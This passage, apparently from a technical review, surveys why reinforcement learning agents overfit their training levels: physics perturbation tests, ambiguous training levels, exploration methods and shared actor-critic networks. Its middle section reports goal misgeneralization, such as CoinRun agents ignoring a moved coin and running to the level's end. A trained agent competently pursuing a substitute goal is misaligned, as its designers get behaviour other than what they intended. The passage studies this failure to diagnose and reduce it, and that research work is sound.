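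| Quantity | Mild change | Severe change |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity, motor strength | × 0.9 or 1.1 | × 0.6 or 1.4 |
| Mass | × 0.85 to 1.15 | × 0.70 to 0.85, or 1.15 to 1.30 |
| Friction | × 0.7 to 1.3 | × 0.5 to 0.7, or 1.3 to 1.5 |
| Length of body parts | × 0.95 to 1.05 | × 0.85 to 0.95, or 1.05 to 1.15 |
| Starting state | Numbers × 20 | Lying down, or turned by 90 degrees |
| Push on a hopper | 60 newtons for 0.1 seconds | 119 newtons for 0.08 seconds |
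| Delay of a hopper's commands | 8 milliseconds | 16 milliseconds |

Test pushes need rescaling for bodies of different mass, because a force $F$ acting for a time $t$ changes the speed of a mass $m$ by $Ft/m$. A push of 60 newtons for 0.1 seconds changes a 4-kilogram body's speed by 1.5 metres per second and a 40-kilogram body's by only 0.15. The push should also come at different moments in the stride, since a leg in the air can't brace the body.

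After testing changes one at a time, evaluators can combine two or more. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025) tested simulated runners in horizontal and vertical wind and plotted the return for every pair of wind strengths on a grid, with the training range outlined. Such a plot shows whether the return falls gradually outside the training range or drops sharply at its edge.

### Brittle policy or impossible task?

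A hopper with 40% of its normal strength may be unable to hop at all, in which case its failure is no sign of overfitting. As with the altered games, the best check is to compare the policy with a specialist, a second agent trained on the changed setting. With $R$ for the return on that setting, the share of the achievable score that the original policy keeps is

$$\text{share kept} = \frac{R_{\text{policy}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{specialist}} - R_{\text{random}}}.$$

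Suppose a policy scores 3,000 on the normal body and 900 on a heavier one, where random play scores 20. If a specialist trained on the heavier body scores 2,800 there, the policy has kept 32% of the specialist's gain over random play and is brittle. If the specialist scores 950, the policy has kept 95% of that gain, and the heavier body is just harder to move.

Packer and colleagues trained and tested agents on E, the extreme settings, but their three summary figures leave out the result, so a low extrapolation score doesn't show how much success was possible. Extreme settings can also be easier than normal ones. In their MountainCar task, where a car has to climb a hill, PPO scored 84% on interpolation and 90% on extrapolation. Plots of the reward over the whole range suggested that many extreme settings gave the car a much stronger push. A single average over weak and strong settings, or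 light and heavy ones, would hide this, so each direction needs its own score.

If the specialist trained from scratch fails, as DQN did in the heaviest *Freeway* traffic, the task may still be possible, so a second specialist should start from the original policy.

A specialist policy for a body that has fallen or been knocked off balance only needs to learn to recover. *SafeExplorer* (2026) trained separate recovery policies from heavily randomized starting states and gave no reward for moving forward, leaving rewards that favoured survival and a normal pose. The policies for HalfCheetah and a four-legged robot regained stability with high probability. If a recovery policy can right the body after a push and the original policy can't do so from the same state, the failure is due to the original policy.

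## When the training levels do not settle the right action

A test can show that an agent fails on new levels without showing why. One possible cause is that more than one rule earns full reward on the training levels. If the exit is green and in the top right corner of every training maze, an agent can earn full reward by heading for the green square or by heading for the corner. A maze with a green exit somewhere else would separate the two rules, but the agent never sees one in training.

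### Details that track progress

Song and colleagues found agents relying on such a detail in the *Sonic* benchmark. A saliency map highlighted the timer, along with clouds and textures in the background. The game plays out in much the same way each time, so an agent can roughly judge its progress from the timer. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 points. When Song and colleagues blacked out the scoreboard during training, the test score rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with the Nature-CNN network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with IMPALA-CNN. These gains are only about 10%, though they are two to three times the standard deviation between runs, which was 40. The agents could still use other irrelevant details, such as the background, which scrolled past as the character moved right.

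Song and colleagues call this observational overfitting. To isolate it, they kept the game itself the same on every level and changed only what the agent saw. Each observation had two parts, $f(s)$ and $g_\theta(s)$. Both contained everything the agent needed to know about the state $s$, but $f$ was the same on all levels and $g_\theta$ scrambled the state differently on each level $\theta$. In a simple control problem where the best action is a weighted sum of the observations, let $K_f$ and $K_\theta$ be the weights that recover the best action from each part alone. Every policy of the form

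$$a = \alpha K_f\, f(s) + (1-\alpha) K_\theta\, g_\theta(s)$$

then acts perfectly on level $\theta$, whatever the value of $\alpha$. On a new level, only $\alpha = 1$ works. For a one-step version of the problem, Song and colleagues proved that ordinary training from a random start can't remove the part of the policy that depends on $g_\theta$. In experiments on the full problem, the generalization gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs. Extra layers narrowed it, although stacked linear layers can't express anything that a single layer can't.

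The choice between rules that work equally well in training therefore depends partly on the network. Song and colleagues also trained 16 networks, most of them designed to classify images, on 100 CoinRun levels. Thirteen earned the full 10 points in training, but their test scores ranged from 3.0 to 6.5.

### The coin that moved

In ordinary CoinRun, the coin is always at the right end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on such levels and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

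Langosco and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. In a capability failure, the agent dies or gets stuck. In goal misgeneralization, it keeps its skills but uses them to reach something other than what earned the reward in training. The score is low in both cases, so the experimenter has to record the agent's behavior as well as its score.

An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it sometimes. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the moved coin on 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it on 55.50%, so most of the coins the standard agent got were probably just in its way. The standard agent had trained on 100,000 levels. Agents trained on only 16,000 had almost no generalization gap on ordinary CoinRun, so testing on held-out ordinary levels would not have revealed the problem. Training on more levels from the same generator would not have helped either,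 because the coin is at the end of all of them.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random positions in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find it everywhere. The failure was harder to fix in a maze game whose training levels always had a piece of cheese in the top right corner. When Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

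In another maze experiment, the agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training had shown whether colour or shape mattered, so neither choice is wrong unless the designer had one in mind.

The actor and critic of a single PPO agent can learn different rules. In CoinRun experiments by Langosco and colleagues, the critic's value estimates were high at the end of a level whether or not a coin was visible there, and highest when the agent stood beside the final wall. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 episodes in which it got that far. Apparently the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value being next to the wall.

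*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks whether an agent is pursuing a suspected substitute for the true goal. It tests the agent separately on levels where the two goals coincide and levels where they differ, and on the second kind it also scores the agent on reaching the substitute. In two of its maze games, agents did well wherever the goals coincided. Where the goals differed, agents with low scores on the true goal had high scores on the substitute, which suggests that they had learned the wrong goal rather than lacked skill. The same check would suit the *Pong* agents that followed the opponent's paddle.

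### Guessing in an unfamiliar level

In these examples, the generator never produced levels where the competing rules led to different actions. Ghosh and colleagues showed that a similar problem arises even when the test levels come from the same generator and the screen shows everything relevant.

One example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can use a map, which is always right if read correctly, or look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time. The robot can learn to read the maps of its training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. In a new zoo, it may misread the map. If it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows, but training never rewards choosing the windows over the map.

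Ghosh and colleagues turn this into a general argument. Let $D$ be everything the agent has experienced in training. Many different environments $M$ are consistent with $D$, and each has some probability $P(M \mid D)$ of being the true one. When the agent enters a new level, it doesn't know which of them it is in, and the answer stays the same for the whole episode. A decision problem in which something important is hidden from the agent is a partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP. In this case, the agent's own lack of knowledge hides the answer, even though the screen shows the full state. Ghosh and colleagues therefore call it an epistemic POMDP. The expected test return of a policy $\pi$ is its average return over the possible environments,

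$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right],$$

provided that the true environment really comes from the distribution the agent started with.

If nothing is hidden from the agent, some policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal, and standard algorithms are designed to find such a policy. If something is hidden, the best policy usually depends on what the agent has already tried, and the best policy without memory usually has to randomize.

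In an invented example, an agent reaches a fork in a new maze. Based on its training mazes, the left corridor is correct with probability 0.8 and the right corridor with probability 0.2. If the agent chooses wrongly, it loses 1 point and returns to the fork, where the screen looks the same as before. The episode ends after a correct choice or 20 wrong ones.

| Strategy | First choice correct | Average number of wrong choices |
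|---|---|---|
| Always left | 80% | 4.0 |
| Left with probability 0.8 | 68% | 1.0 |
| Toss a fair coin | 50% | 1.0 |
| Left with probability 2/3 | 60% | 0.8 |
| Left first, then right | 80% | 0.2 |

Always going left is most likely to be right the first time, so it would be the best strategy if only the first choice counted, as in image classification. But in one maze out of five it fails 20 times in a row, and without the limit it would fail forever. The DQN agent failed in the same way in the clothing game, where it kept repeating its wrong label. Tossing a coin is right less often at first, but it rarely takes long to find the right direction.

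The figure of 2/3 comes from minimizing the expected number of wrong choices. If the agent goes left with probability $q$, that number (ignoring the limit) is

$$0.8\,\frac{1-q}{q} + 0.2\,\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

In general, the best memoryless policy chooses each option with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. Here the square roots are in the ratio 2 to 1. An agent with memory does better by ruling out the corridor it has already tried.

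Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere doesn't solve the problem, because the randomness has to be where the agent is uncertain. Suppose there are ten forks in a row, and the goal lies at the end of either ten left turns or ten right turns. Any other route leads back to the start. A good memoryless policy tosses a coin at the first fork and then keeps to that side, so it succeeds half the time. If it also turns the wrong way 10% of the time at each later fork, it succeeds only 19% of the time. PPO policies keep some randomness after training, which helped them in Keshari's *Miner* tests.

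### Training several policies at once

An agent needs a way to tell when it is uncertain. Ghosh and colleagues' method, LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP), trains four PPO policies, each on a different random sample of the training levels. Each sample is drawn with replacement and is the same size as the full training set, so it misses about 37% of the levels. Where the training levels determine the right action, the four policies should agree.

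LEEP combines several policies by taking the highest probability that any of them gives to each action and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If three policies go left with probability 0.95 and a fourth goes right with probability 0.95, the combined policy chooses each side half the time. Averaging the four policies would give left a probability of 0.725. During training, a penalty keeps each policy close to the combined one.

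Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four Procgen games with 200 training levels. It beat PPO on new levels in *Maze*, *Heist* and *Dodgeball* and matched it in *BigFish*. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's test return fell during training to below that of the untrained policy, and LEEP avoided this. In *Maze*, an ensemble without the penalty beat PPO but did worse than LEEP, as did a version of LEEP that averaged the policies.

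### Exploring when the policies disagree

One response to overfitting is to make the agent ignore irrelevant details, such as colours. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) tested the limits of this idea by hiding a maze's walls and goal, so that the agent saw only its own position and had no irrelevant details to ignore. The agent had a memory and could find the walls by bumping into them.

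An agent trained on 128 mazes solved 85% of them, but on new mazes its score never rose above that of the untrained policy. It had learned to recognize each maze from the moves that succeeded and then follow a stored route. Searching systematically, for example by keeping a hand on the right-hand wall, would also work in new mazes. But following a stored route is faster, so the training reward favoured memorizing routes, which doesn't transfer.

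Zisselman and colleagues therefore trained a separate policy to explore. It earned a reward at each step for reaching a screen unlike those it had already seen in the episode:

$$r(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t' \rVert,$$

where $s_t$ is a shrunken image of the screen and $s_t'$ is the second most similar image from earlier in the episode. With 200 training mazes, this policy's score was only 1.7% lower on new mazes than on the training ones. For a policy trained to reach the goal, the drop was 38.8%. But an explorer is no use alone, as it learns to avoid the goal because reaching it ends the episode.

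The ExpGen method also trains ten ordinary policies. During a test, the agent takes an action if enough of the ten agree on it (six in *Maze*, eight in *Heist*). Otherwise, it follows the exploring policy for a small random number of steps and then checks again. The table shows returns on new levels after training on 200 levels. The IDAAC method trains the policy to ignore irrelevant features.

| Game | Blind agent | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen | IDAAC |
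|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Maze* | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 5.6 |
| *Heist* | 3.5 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 3.5 |
| *Jumper* | 3.0 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| *Miner* | 1.5 | 7.8 | 1.1 | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| *BossFight* | 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.5 | 7.7 | 9.8 |
| *BigFish* | 1.0 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| *Plunder* | 4.5 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 23.3 |
| *Dodgeball* | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.2 |

In *Maze* and *Heist*, PPO scored only slightly higher than an agent that can't see, or even lower, while ExpGen made large gains. How the agent explores also matters. When Zisselman and colleagues replaced the exploring policy with random actions, the *Maze* score fell from 8.2 to 6.2, because random steps seldom lead out of a dead end.

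LEEP's very low scores in *Miner* and *BossFight* have a different cause. It scored only 1.9 and 0.3 on the training levels of those games, so it had not learned to play them.

Zisselman and colleagues chose the required level of agreement separately for each game. In five of the 16 games, including *CoinRun* and *BossFight*, they set it to one policy out of ten. A policy always agrees with itself, so ExpGen never explores in those games and should match PPO. But in *StarPilot*, one of the five, it scored 31.0 to PPO's 24.9. The PPO scores came from earlier work, so differences of that size may not be due to the method. The gain in *Heist* is too large to explain this way, and their own comparison without the exploring policy supports the gain in *Maze*.

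Later work also treats mazes as a search problem. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) trained agents to imitate players in *Maze*. Agents that copied fully informed players overfitted, and their test scores slipped with further training. Agents that copied players who lacked some information about the task kept improving on new mazes, presumably because such players have to search. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (2026) shows the agent only the 3 by 3 block of squares around it. One version has a fixed maze with random starts and goals, which separates search skill from the ability to handle new layouts.

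### Habits along the agent's own path

An agent can also create the ambiguity itself, within a single level, which *Bad Habits* calls policy confounding. In the paper's main example, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start of a small maze and has to reach the goal of that colour. The signal then disappears, so the agent should need to remember it. But once the agent always takes one path for green and another for purple, it can tell the colour from its position and forget the signal without losing any reward.

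The test adds a patch of ice that makes the agent slip from one path to the other. PPO's test score rose at first, then fell as the agents settled on their paths. DQN handled the ice when it trained on its last 100,000 steps of experience, which included its early exploration, but did worse with only the last 10,000. Replacing 20% of the actions with random ones protected PPO in this maze, though not in another where the agent must collect a key. Both findings suggest that exploration during training affects test performance.

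*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) traced part of the problem to how the agent learns from its rewards. In the key maze, the agent earns 1 for reaching the door with the key and 0 for reaching it without. Even an agent that moves at random has the key 83% of the time when it stands beside the door, so "always go right here" is usually a good rule. Moving right has a Q-value of 1 with the key and 0 without it, so an agent trained on Q-values gets no penalty for the mistake. The advantage, measured against the average value of that position, is 0.305 with the key and −0.695 without it, so a rare mistake counts more than twice as much as a common success.

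PPO agents trained on advantages did well off their usual path in all three of Suau's small mazes, while agents trained on Q-values did badly. Standard PPO uses advantages, but most versions rescale them within each batch of experience, which removes this benefit. In the key maze, rescaling made the agents fail the test, which may explain PPO's failures in the earlier experiments. Suau draws no conclusion about larger games.

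### Where the explanation works

If agents overfit because the training levels do not settle the right action, adding levels should help only when the new ones distinguish between the competing rules. The CoinRun results fit this prediction well, as do the gains from exploring in *Maze* and *Heist*, where a route that solves one level is of little use in the next.

The explanation does not predict which rule an agent will learn. It gives no advance reason for the maze agents to prefer colour to shape, or for one image network to score twice as high as another with identical training scores. It also does not lead to a single remedy. An ensemble like LEEP's would probably not have helped the CoinRun agents, since policies trained on levels with the coin at the end would all agree on running right. Agreement among policies shows only that they learned the same thing, and Ghosh and colleagues'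 guarantee doesn't cover tests on levels that the training generator could never produce.

Uncertainty about the level also seems to be a small part of the problem in *BigFish* and *Plunder*. IDAAC scored three to four times as high as ExpGen in these games, which suggests that the agents mainly needed to ignore misleading details. All of these methods did badly on new levels of *Dodgeball*, and Zisselman and colleagues suggest that this game may need a different approach altogether.

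## How much of each level the agent explored

An agent may also fail on a new level because it knows too little about its training levels. Once it finds a good route through a level, it mostly repeats that route and learns little about the rest. This doesn't hurt its performance in training, but a new level may start the agent in a kind of place it never visited.

### One grid, two starting points

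Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, isolated this effect in a 5 by 5 grid. In training, the agent always starts in one corner, and the goal is four steps away along the edge. In the test, it starts in the corner diagonally opposite the goal, eight steps away. The agent earns 2 for reaching the goal and loses 0.04 for each move before that, so the best possible return is 1.88 from the training start and 1.72 from the test start.

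Both agents in the experiment use tabular Q-learning and choose among four moves in each square. There is no neural network that could latch on to a misleading detail. The agents differ only in how they explore. The first is ε-greedy, meaning that it takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest value. The second uses an upper confidence bound, or UCB, and takes the action that maximizes

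$$Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}},$$

where $t$ is the number of steps so far and $N(s,a)$ is how often the agent has tried action $a$ in square $s$. An action it has rarely tried gets a large bonus.

Jiang and colleagues tried ten values of ε and ten of $c$, with 100 agents per value, and kept the ε and the $c$ that gave the best test return. The ε-greedy and UCB agents both quickly learned the best route from the training start. From the new start, the UCB agents reliably took the best route, while the ε-greedy agents did much worse on average and varied widely.

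Agents did best in the test with settings that made them explore heavily. The best ε was 0.9, so even the weaker agents, which used ε-greedy exploration, acted at random 90% of the time. The best $c$ for the UCB agents was 45. After 10,000 steps spread evenly over the 100 combinations of square and action, that gives an exploration bonus of about 13.7, nearly seven times the reward for reaching the goal, so the UCB agents were in effect always choosing the action they had tried least in their current square.

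A known bound on Q-learning helps to explain the result. To bring every value within $\delta$ of the truth, an agent needs a number of steps that grows mainly as

$$\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}\,(1-\gamma)^5\,\delta^2},$$

where $\mu_{\min}$ is the share of its steps spent on the combination of square and action it visits least. Perfectly even exploration of the grid makes this share 1 in 100. If an agent visits some combination only once in 10,000 steps, it needs about a hundred times as many steps. Every episode returns the agent to the same corner, so the values near that corner become accurate long before the distant ones do.

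Two details of the experiment qualify the conclusion. The learning rate fell from 0.05 at the first step to 0.0005 by step 10,000, so anything an agent found late barely changed its table. This probably widened the difference. Jiang and colleagues also tested two algorithms that use the outcome of a whole episode to update every step in it. Both explored in simple random ways but still did better than the ε-greedy Q-learner, though not as well as UCB. Part of the failure therefore comes from how slowly one-step updates carry the reward back to distant squares.

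### Exploring where the estimates disagree

An agent that plays from screen pixels rarely sees exactly the same image often enough for counting to be useful. For larger games, Jiang and colleagues replaced the count with the disagreement between several value estimates, in a method called Exploration via Distributional Ensemble (EDE). It builds on QR-DQN, a version of DQN that predicts 200 quantiles of the return each action might lead to. EDE gives one network five output sections, called heads, and trains each on different samples of the agent's experience.

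Let $\theta_{ij}$ be head $i$'s estimate of quantile $j$ for a certain action, and $\bar\theta_j$ the average of that quantile over the $M$ heads. With $N$ quantiles, the agent's uncertainty is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{epi}} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(\theta_{ij}-\bar\theta_j\right)^2.$$

In an invented example, two heads each predict a low and a high quantile of the return. For the first action, both heads predict 2 and 10. For the second, one head predicts 4 for both quantiles and the other predicts 8 for both. Both actions have an average value of 6. The uncertainty about the first action is 0 because the heads agree on how much its return varies. The uncertainty about the second is 4 because the heads disagree, and more experience could settle which is right.

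This distinction matters because the same screen can lead to different returns in different levels. Practice doesn't remove that variation, so a bonus for it would send the agent back to the same screens without benefit. When Jiang and colleagues based the bonus on both kinds of uncertainty, test scores were significantly lower.

During training, EDE takes the action with the highest sum of value and weighted uncertainty. It plays 64 copies of the game at once, each with its own weight, ranging from about 0.5 to 18. Some copies therefore keep exploring after the agent has mastered its training levels.

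### Results on Procgen and Crafter

Jiang and colleagues trained EDE under Procgen's easy protocol, with five runs per game, and chose its settings on *BigFish* alone. On new levels, EDE's median normalized score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, and its interquartile mean was more than twice as high. EDE also beat IDAAC, the PPO-based method that ignores irrelevant features, on both measures, although IDAAC's settings had been tuned for each game. The two methods had similar ordinary means.

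The comparison with PPO looks different game by game. These are the returns for half of the games.

| Game | PPO, training | PPO, new levels | PPO gap | EDE, training | EDE, new levels | EDE gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BigFish* | 9.2 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 27.5 | 22.1 | 5.4 |
| *Dodgeball* | 5.3 | 1.6 | 3.7 | 15.9 | 13.3 | 2.6 |
| *Leaper* | 5.5 | 4.9 | 0.6 | 9.0 | 6.4 | 2.6 |
| *Climber* | 6.9 | 5.6 | 1.3 | 10.0 | 5.7 | 4.3 |
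| *Jumper* | 8.3 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 9.0 | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| *Heist* | 7.1 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| *CoinRun* | 9.4 | 8.6 | 0.8 | 6.6 | 6.7 | −0.1 |
| *Miner* | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

EDE scored higher than PPO on new levels in eight of the 16 games and lower in the other eight. Its best result was in *Dodgeball*, where IDAAC and the methods that explore at test time had done badly. In *Miner*, it barely learned the training levels. In *Heist*, it learned the training levels as well as PPO did but did worse on new ones, although exploring at test time had helped in that game.

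Crafter is a survival game that generates a new world for every episode. In ten runs of a million steps per method, EDE scored 11.7%, against 4.3% for Rainbow, 4.6% for PPO and 10.0% for DreamerV2, an agent that learns a model of the game. A specialized network with about a hundred times as many parameters reached 12.1%. Jiang and colleagues built EDE on Rainbow and attribute the improvement to exploration, but they also changed how the agent represents returns, how it samples past experience and how much of it each update uses, so exploration may not explain all of the improvement. Because no world repeats, Crafter scores can't show whether an agent has overfitted to its training levels.

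### Better players or less overfitting?

EDE's gains on Procgen could come from faster learning rather than less overfitting. An agent that explores well finds rewards sooner, so it learns more from the same number of steps. An agent that plays better usually scores higher on new levels too, even if it overfits as much as before.

*BigFish* fits this description. EDE's return was 18.4 higher than PPO's on new levels and 18.3 higher on training levels, so the gap was almost the same. As a share of the training return, the gap was 60% for PPO and 20% for EDE, so how much EDE improved depends on the measure. Over the 16 games, EDE's gap was larger than PPO's in seven, smaller in seven and equal in two. One of the smaller gaps was in *Miner*, where the agent had learned almost nothing, so its return had little room to drop on new levels.

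Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that exploration may help simply by speeding up training, and say that both explanations can be true. They compared seven other algorithms and found that in many Procgen games the ones with higher training scores also had higher test scores. They define better generalization as a higher test return after the same number of training steps. Faster learning counts as better generalization by that definition, but not as less overfitting if overfitting means the gap between training and test scores.

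The grid experiment avoids the problem because both agents were optimal from the starting square used in training. But the starting square used in testing was one the agents could have visited during training. New Procgen levels have layouts that no training level has, so the grid experiment provides little evidence about them.

### Reachable and unreachable levels

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer made this distinction explicit in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). A state is reachable if some sequence of actions could lead to it during training. A test level is reachable if it starts in such a state, as the test level in the 5 by 5 grid does. An agent that acts perfectly in every reachable state will also be perfect on every reachable test level, even if it is only a lookup table. This is not guaranteed for unreachable levels, which are the ones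 that test generalization in the usual sense.

Their experiment used a small grid of four rooms joined by doorways. The agent sees the whole layout and has to reach a goal. A test level with the same doorways and goal as a training level is reachable, because the agent could have walked to its starting position. A level with new doorways is unreachable, because the agent can't move walls. They trained DQN agents on 40 starting situations and tested them on 40 reachable and 40 unreachable ones.

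The agents began by choosing every action at random and ended by choosing 1% of them at random. Weltevrede and colleagues varied only how long this decline took, from the first 50,000 steps to the full 500,000. They made the agents' memory large enough to keep every step, so early exploration stayed in the training data. With 100 runs per setting, longer exploration raised the scores on both kinds of test level and left the training scores mostly unchanged. This is the clearest answer to the objection, because the agents had equal numbers of steps and about equal skill on their training levels.

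A longer run of a million training steps gave similar evidence. The agents stopped exploring halfway through, and their test scores then declined as repeated routes filled their memory. Another group drew its training examples evenly from all the combinations of state and action in memory. Its test scores kept rising, and it scored higher than the first group on everything except the training levels.

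Exploration must help on unreachable levels for some reason other than practice on the right states. To find it, Weltevrede and colleagues froze the earlier layers of the trained networks and retrained the last part only on data from the best routes. The networks quickly recovered their old scores, including the higher test scores of the agents that had explored more. Exploration had therefore improved the features that the early layers extract from the screen.

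### Exploring first, then playing

*Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how exploring familiar levels can help in unfamiliar ones. Each level is a cross with the goal in the centre, and an agent at the tip of one arm can also jump to the tip of the next. The four training levels each have a different background colour and starting arm. An agent that always takes the best route sees only one arm of each level, so it can choose its moves by colour alone. If it visits all four arms in every level, the colour no longer predicts the right move.

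PPO learned all four levels but did not reliably solve the same crosses on a white background. Agents trained with the Explore-Go method did significantly better over 100 runs. Weltevrede and colleagues compare exploration to data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training data. The arm that the agent visits on a green background serves as a recoloured copy of the same arm on a blue background.

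Explore-Go begins each training episode by exploring without regard to reward for a random length of time, up to a fixed maximum. The agent then plays normally from wherever it ended up, and it learns only from this second part. A robot walker gets a similar benefit from starting some episodes lying on the ground, but the experimenter has to choose those starting states, whereas Explore-Go finds its own by acting in the level. Explore-Go also works with PPO, which has to learn from its own current play.

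*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) explains why the exploratory steps are left out. Each Q-learning update relies on the estimated value of the next state, and an exploring agent often moves on before finding out whether that estimate was right. The agent then trains on wrong values, which can create new false associations. When it instead stops exploring and plays normally from an unusual state, it sees what its own choices lead to.

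They tested this idea with 200 training levels and 200 unreachable test levels of the four-room game, using 20 runs per method.

- Adding random moves to the DQN agent's memory left its training score almost unchanged and raised its test score slightly, but its value estimates became less accurate.
- Two DQN variants that explored throughout training covered more of the levels than Explore-Go did, yet their values were less accurate and they did worse on new levels.
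- Adding the exploratory steps back into Explore-Go's memory also made the values less accurate and lowered the test score.

One of the two variants uses EDE's idea of giving each copy of the game its own amount of exploration, but with visit counts instead of the five heads. The result therefore doesn't show that Explore-Go would beat the full EDE method.

These experiments also control for sample efficiency, because the step counts include the exploration phase and Explore-Go learns from fewer steps than the other methods. With PPO, Explore-Go ended with a lower training score and a higher test score, the opposite of what the objection implies. In a first-person maze from the shooter *Doom*, with four goal positions in training and 14 in the test, training scores were similar and Explore-Go did significantly better on new goals. On two simulated control tasks, it had at most a slight advantage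 when the agent received positions and speeds directly, but it clearly helped on one of them when the agent received images.

Explore-Go has not shown such clear benefits on Procgen. In the earlier paper, Weltevrede and colleagues compared it with PPO on all 16 games, with five runs each. On new levels, they found no significant difference in 11 games, a possible gain in *BigFish*, *Plunder* and *StarPilot*, and a possible loss in *Chaser* and *Ninja*. In the three games with a possible gain, other objects move on their own, so the screen changes a lot even if the agent hardly explores. Weltevrede and colleagues suspect that their exploring agent was too weak to reach interesting places in the other games. The strongest evidence that exploration reduces overfitting therefore comes from small grids and a few simple tasks, while the largest gains on Procgen come from a method that also changed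 how well the agents learned.

### What no amount of exploration can show

Exploration can only add states that are reachable in the training levels. It can break a false association if the agent could have seen the misleading detail paired with a different correct action, as in the coloured crosses. In ordinary CoinRun, an agent could visit every corner of all its training levels and never see a coin anywhere but at the end. The *Pong* agents that followed the opponent's paddle would have the same problem, since none of their actions freeze the opponent. Even so, random actions during CoinRun training do help on new *ordinary* levels.

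Even the success on white backgrounds depended on the four training levels having different colours. If all four had been blue, exploring them would have taught the agent nothing about how to handle other colours. Weltevrede and colleagues point out that an agent can act correctly in every reachable state and still do arbitrarily badly on unreachable levels. Its behaviour there depends on how its network generalises from what it has learned.

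In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) study policy distillation, in which a new network learns to copy the choices of a trained agent. They recommend training several copies on as many different states from the training levels as possible and averaging them. In their experiments, an ensemble made this way generalized significantly better than the original agent. This result is also relevant to the objection about faster learning, because the original agent has already finished training when the copying starts.

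Their theory covers levels that are transformed versions of one another. In one example, a robot arm has to touch a target, and the training levels place its shoulder at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees around the target. In the test, the shoulder can be at any angle. The bound on the test return depends on

$$\kappa = \max_{g}\,\min_{b}\,\lVert \psi(g) - \psi(b) \rVert,$$

where $\psi(g)$ is the matrix for any possible rotation and $\psi(b)$ the matrix for a rotation that occurs in training. In words, $\kappa$ is the distance from the worst-covered test case to the nearest training case. For rotations of points in a plane, it is $2\sin(22.5°) \approx 0.77$ with four evenly spaced training angles and about 0.39 with eight. The arm can't move its own shoulder, so exploring the four training levels for longer would leave $\kappa$ at 0.77, and only new training levels would lower it.

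## Value functions that memorize levels

In an actor-critic agent, overfitting can also start in the value function. To predict future return, the critic may need to know facts about a level, such as its length, that don't affect which action is best. If the actor and critic share a network, the policy can inherit features that identify individual training levels. Raileanu and Fergus proposed this explanation in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

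### Two levels that start alike

Their example comes from *Ninja*, a Procgen platform game in which the agent earns 10 for reaching a goal that always lies to its right. Two levels open with the same arrangement of character, bombs and platform, but one has a black background and the other a blue one. The best action in both is to move right. A PPO agent finishes the black level in 24 steps and the blue one in 50, so with a discount factor of 0.999 the two opening screens are worth

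$$10 \times 0.999^{24} \approx 9.76 \quad\text{and}\quad 10 \times 0.999^{50} \approx 9.51.$$

The screen shows only part of the level, so the visible layout doesn't determine which value is right. The critic can predict both values correctly by learning that black backgrounds go with higher values. That association is useless in a new level, because the background doesn't affect the distance to the goal. The values differ by only 0.25, but training pushes the critic to remove errors of any size.

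### The shared network

When the actor and critic share weights, PPO has to train both with a single objective, as Schulman and colleagues pointed out:

$$J(\theta) = J_\pi(\theta) - \alpha_1 J_V(\theta) + \alpha_2 S(\theta).$$

Here $J_\pi$ is the clipped policy objective, $J_V$ is the average of $(V_\theta(s) - V^{\text{target}})^2$, and $S$ is the entropy of the policy, a bonus for keeping some randomness. The weights $\theta$ appear in all three terms. In a typical network, a stack of shared layers processes the screen, and two small output layers turn the result into action probabilities and a value. If $w$ stands for the weights of the shared layers, each update moves them in the direction

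$$\nabla_w J = \nabla_w J_\pi - \alpha_1 \nabla_w J_V + \alpha_2 \nabla_w S.$$

The middle term trains the shared layers to distinguish black backgrounds from blue ones, whether or not the distinction helps the policy. The policy's output layer then receives features that include the background, and it may learn to rely on them if they happen to predict good actions in the training levels.

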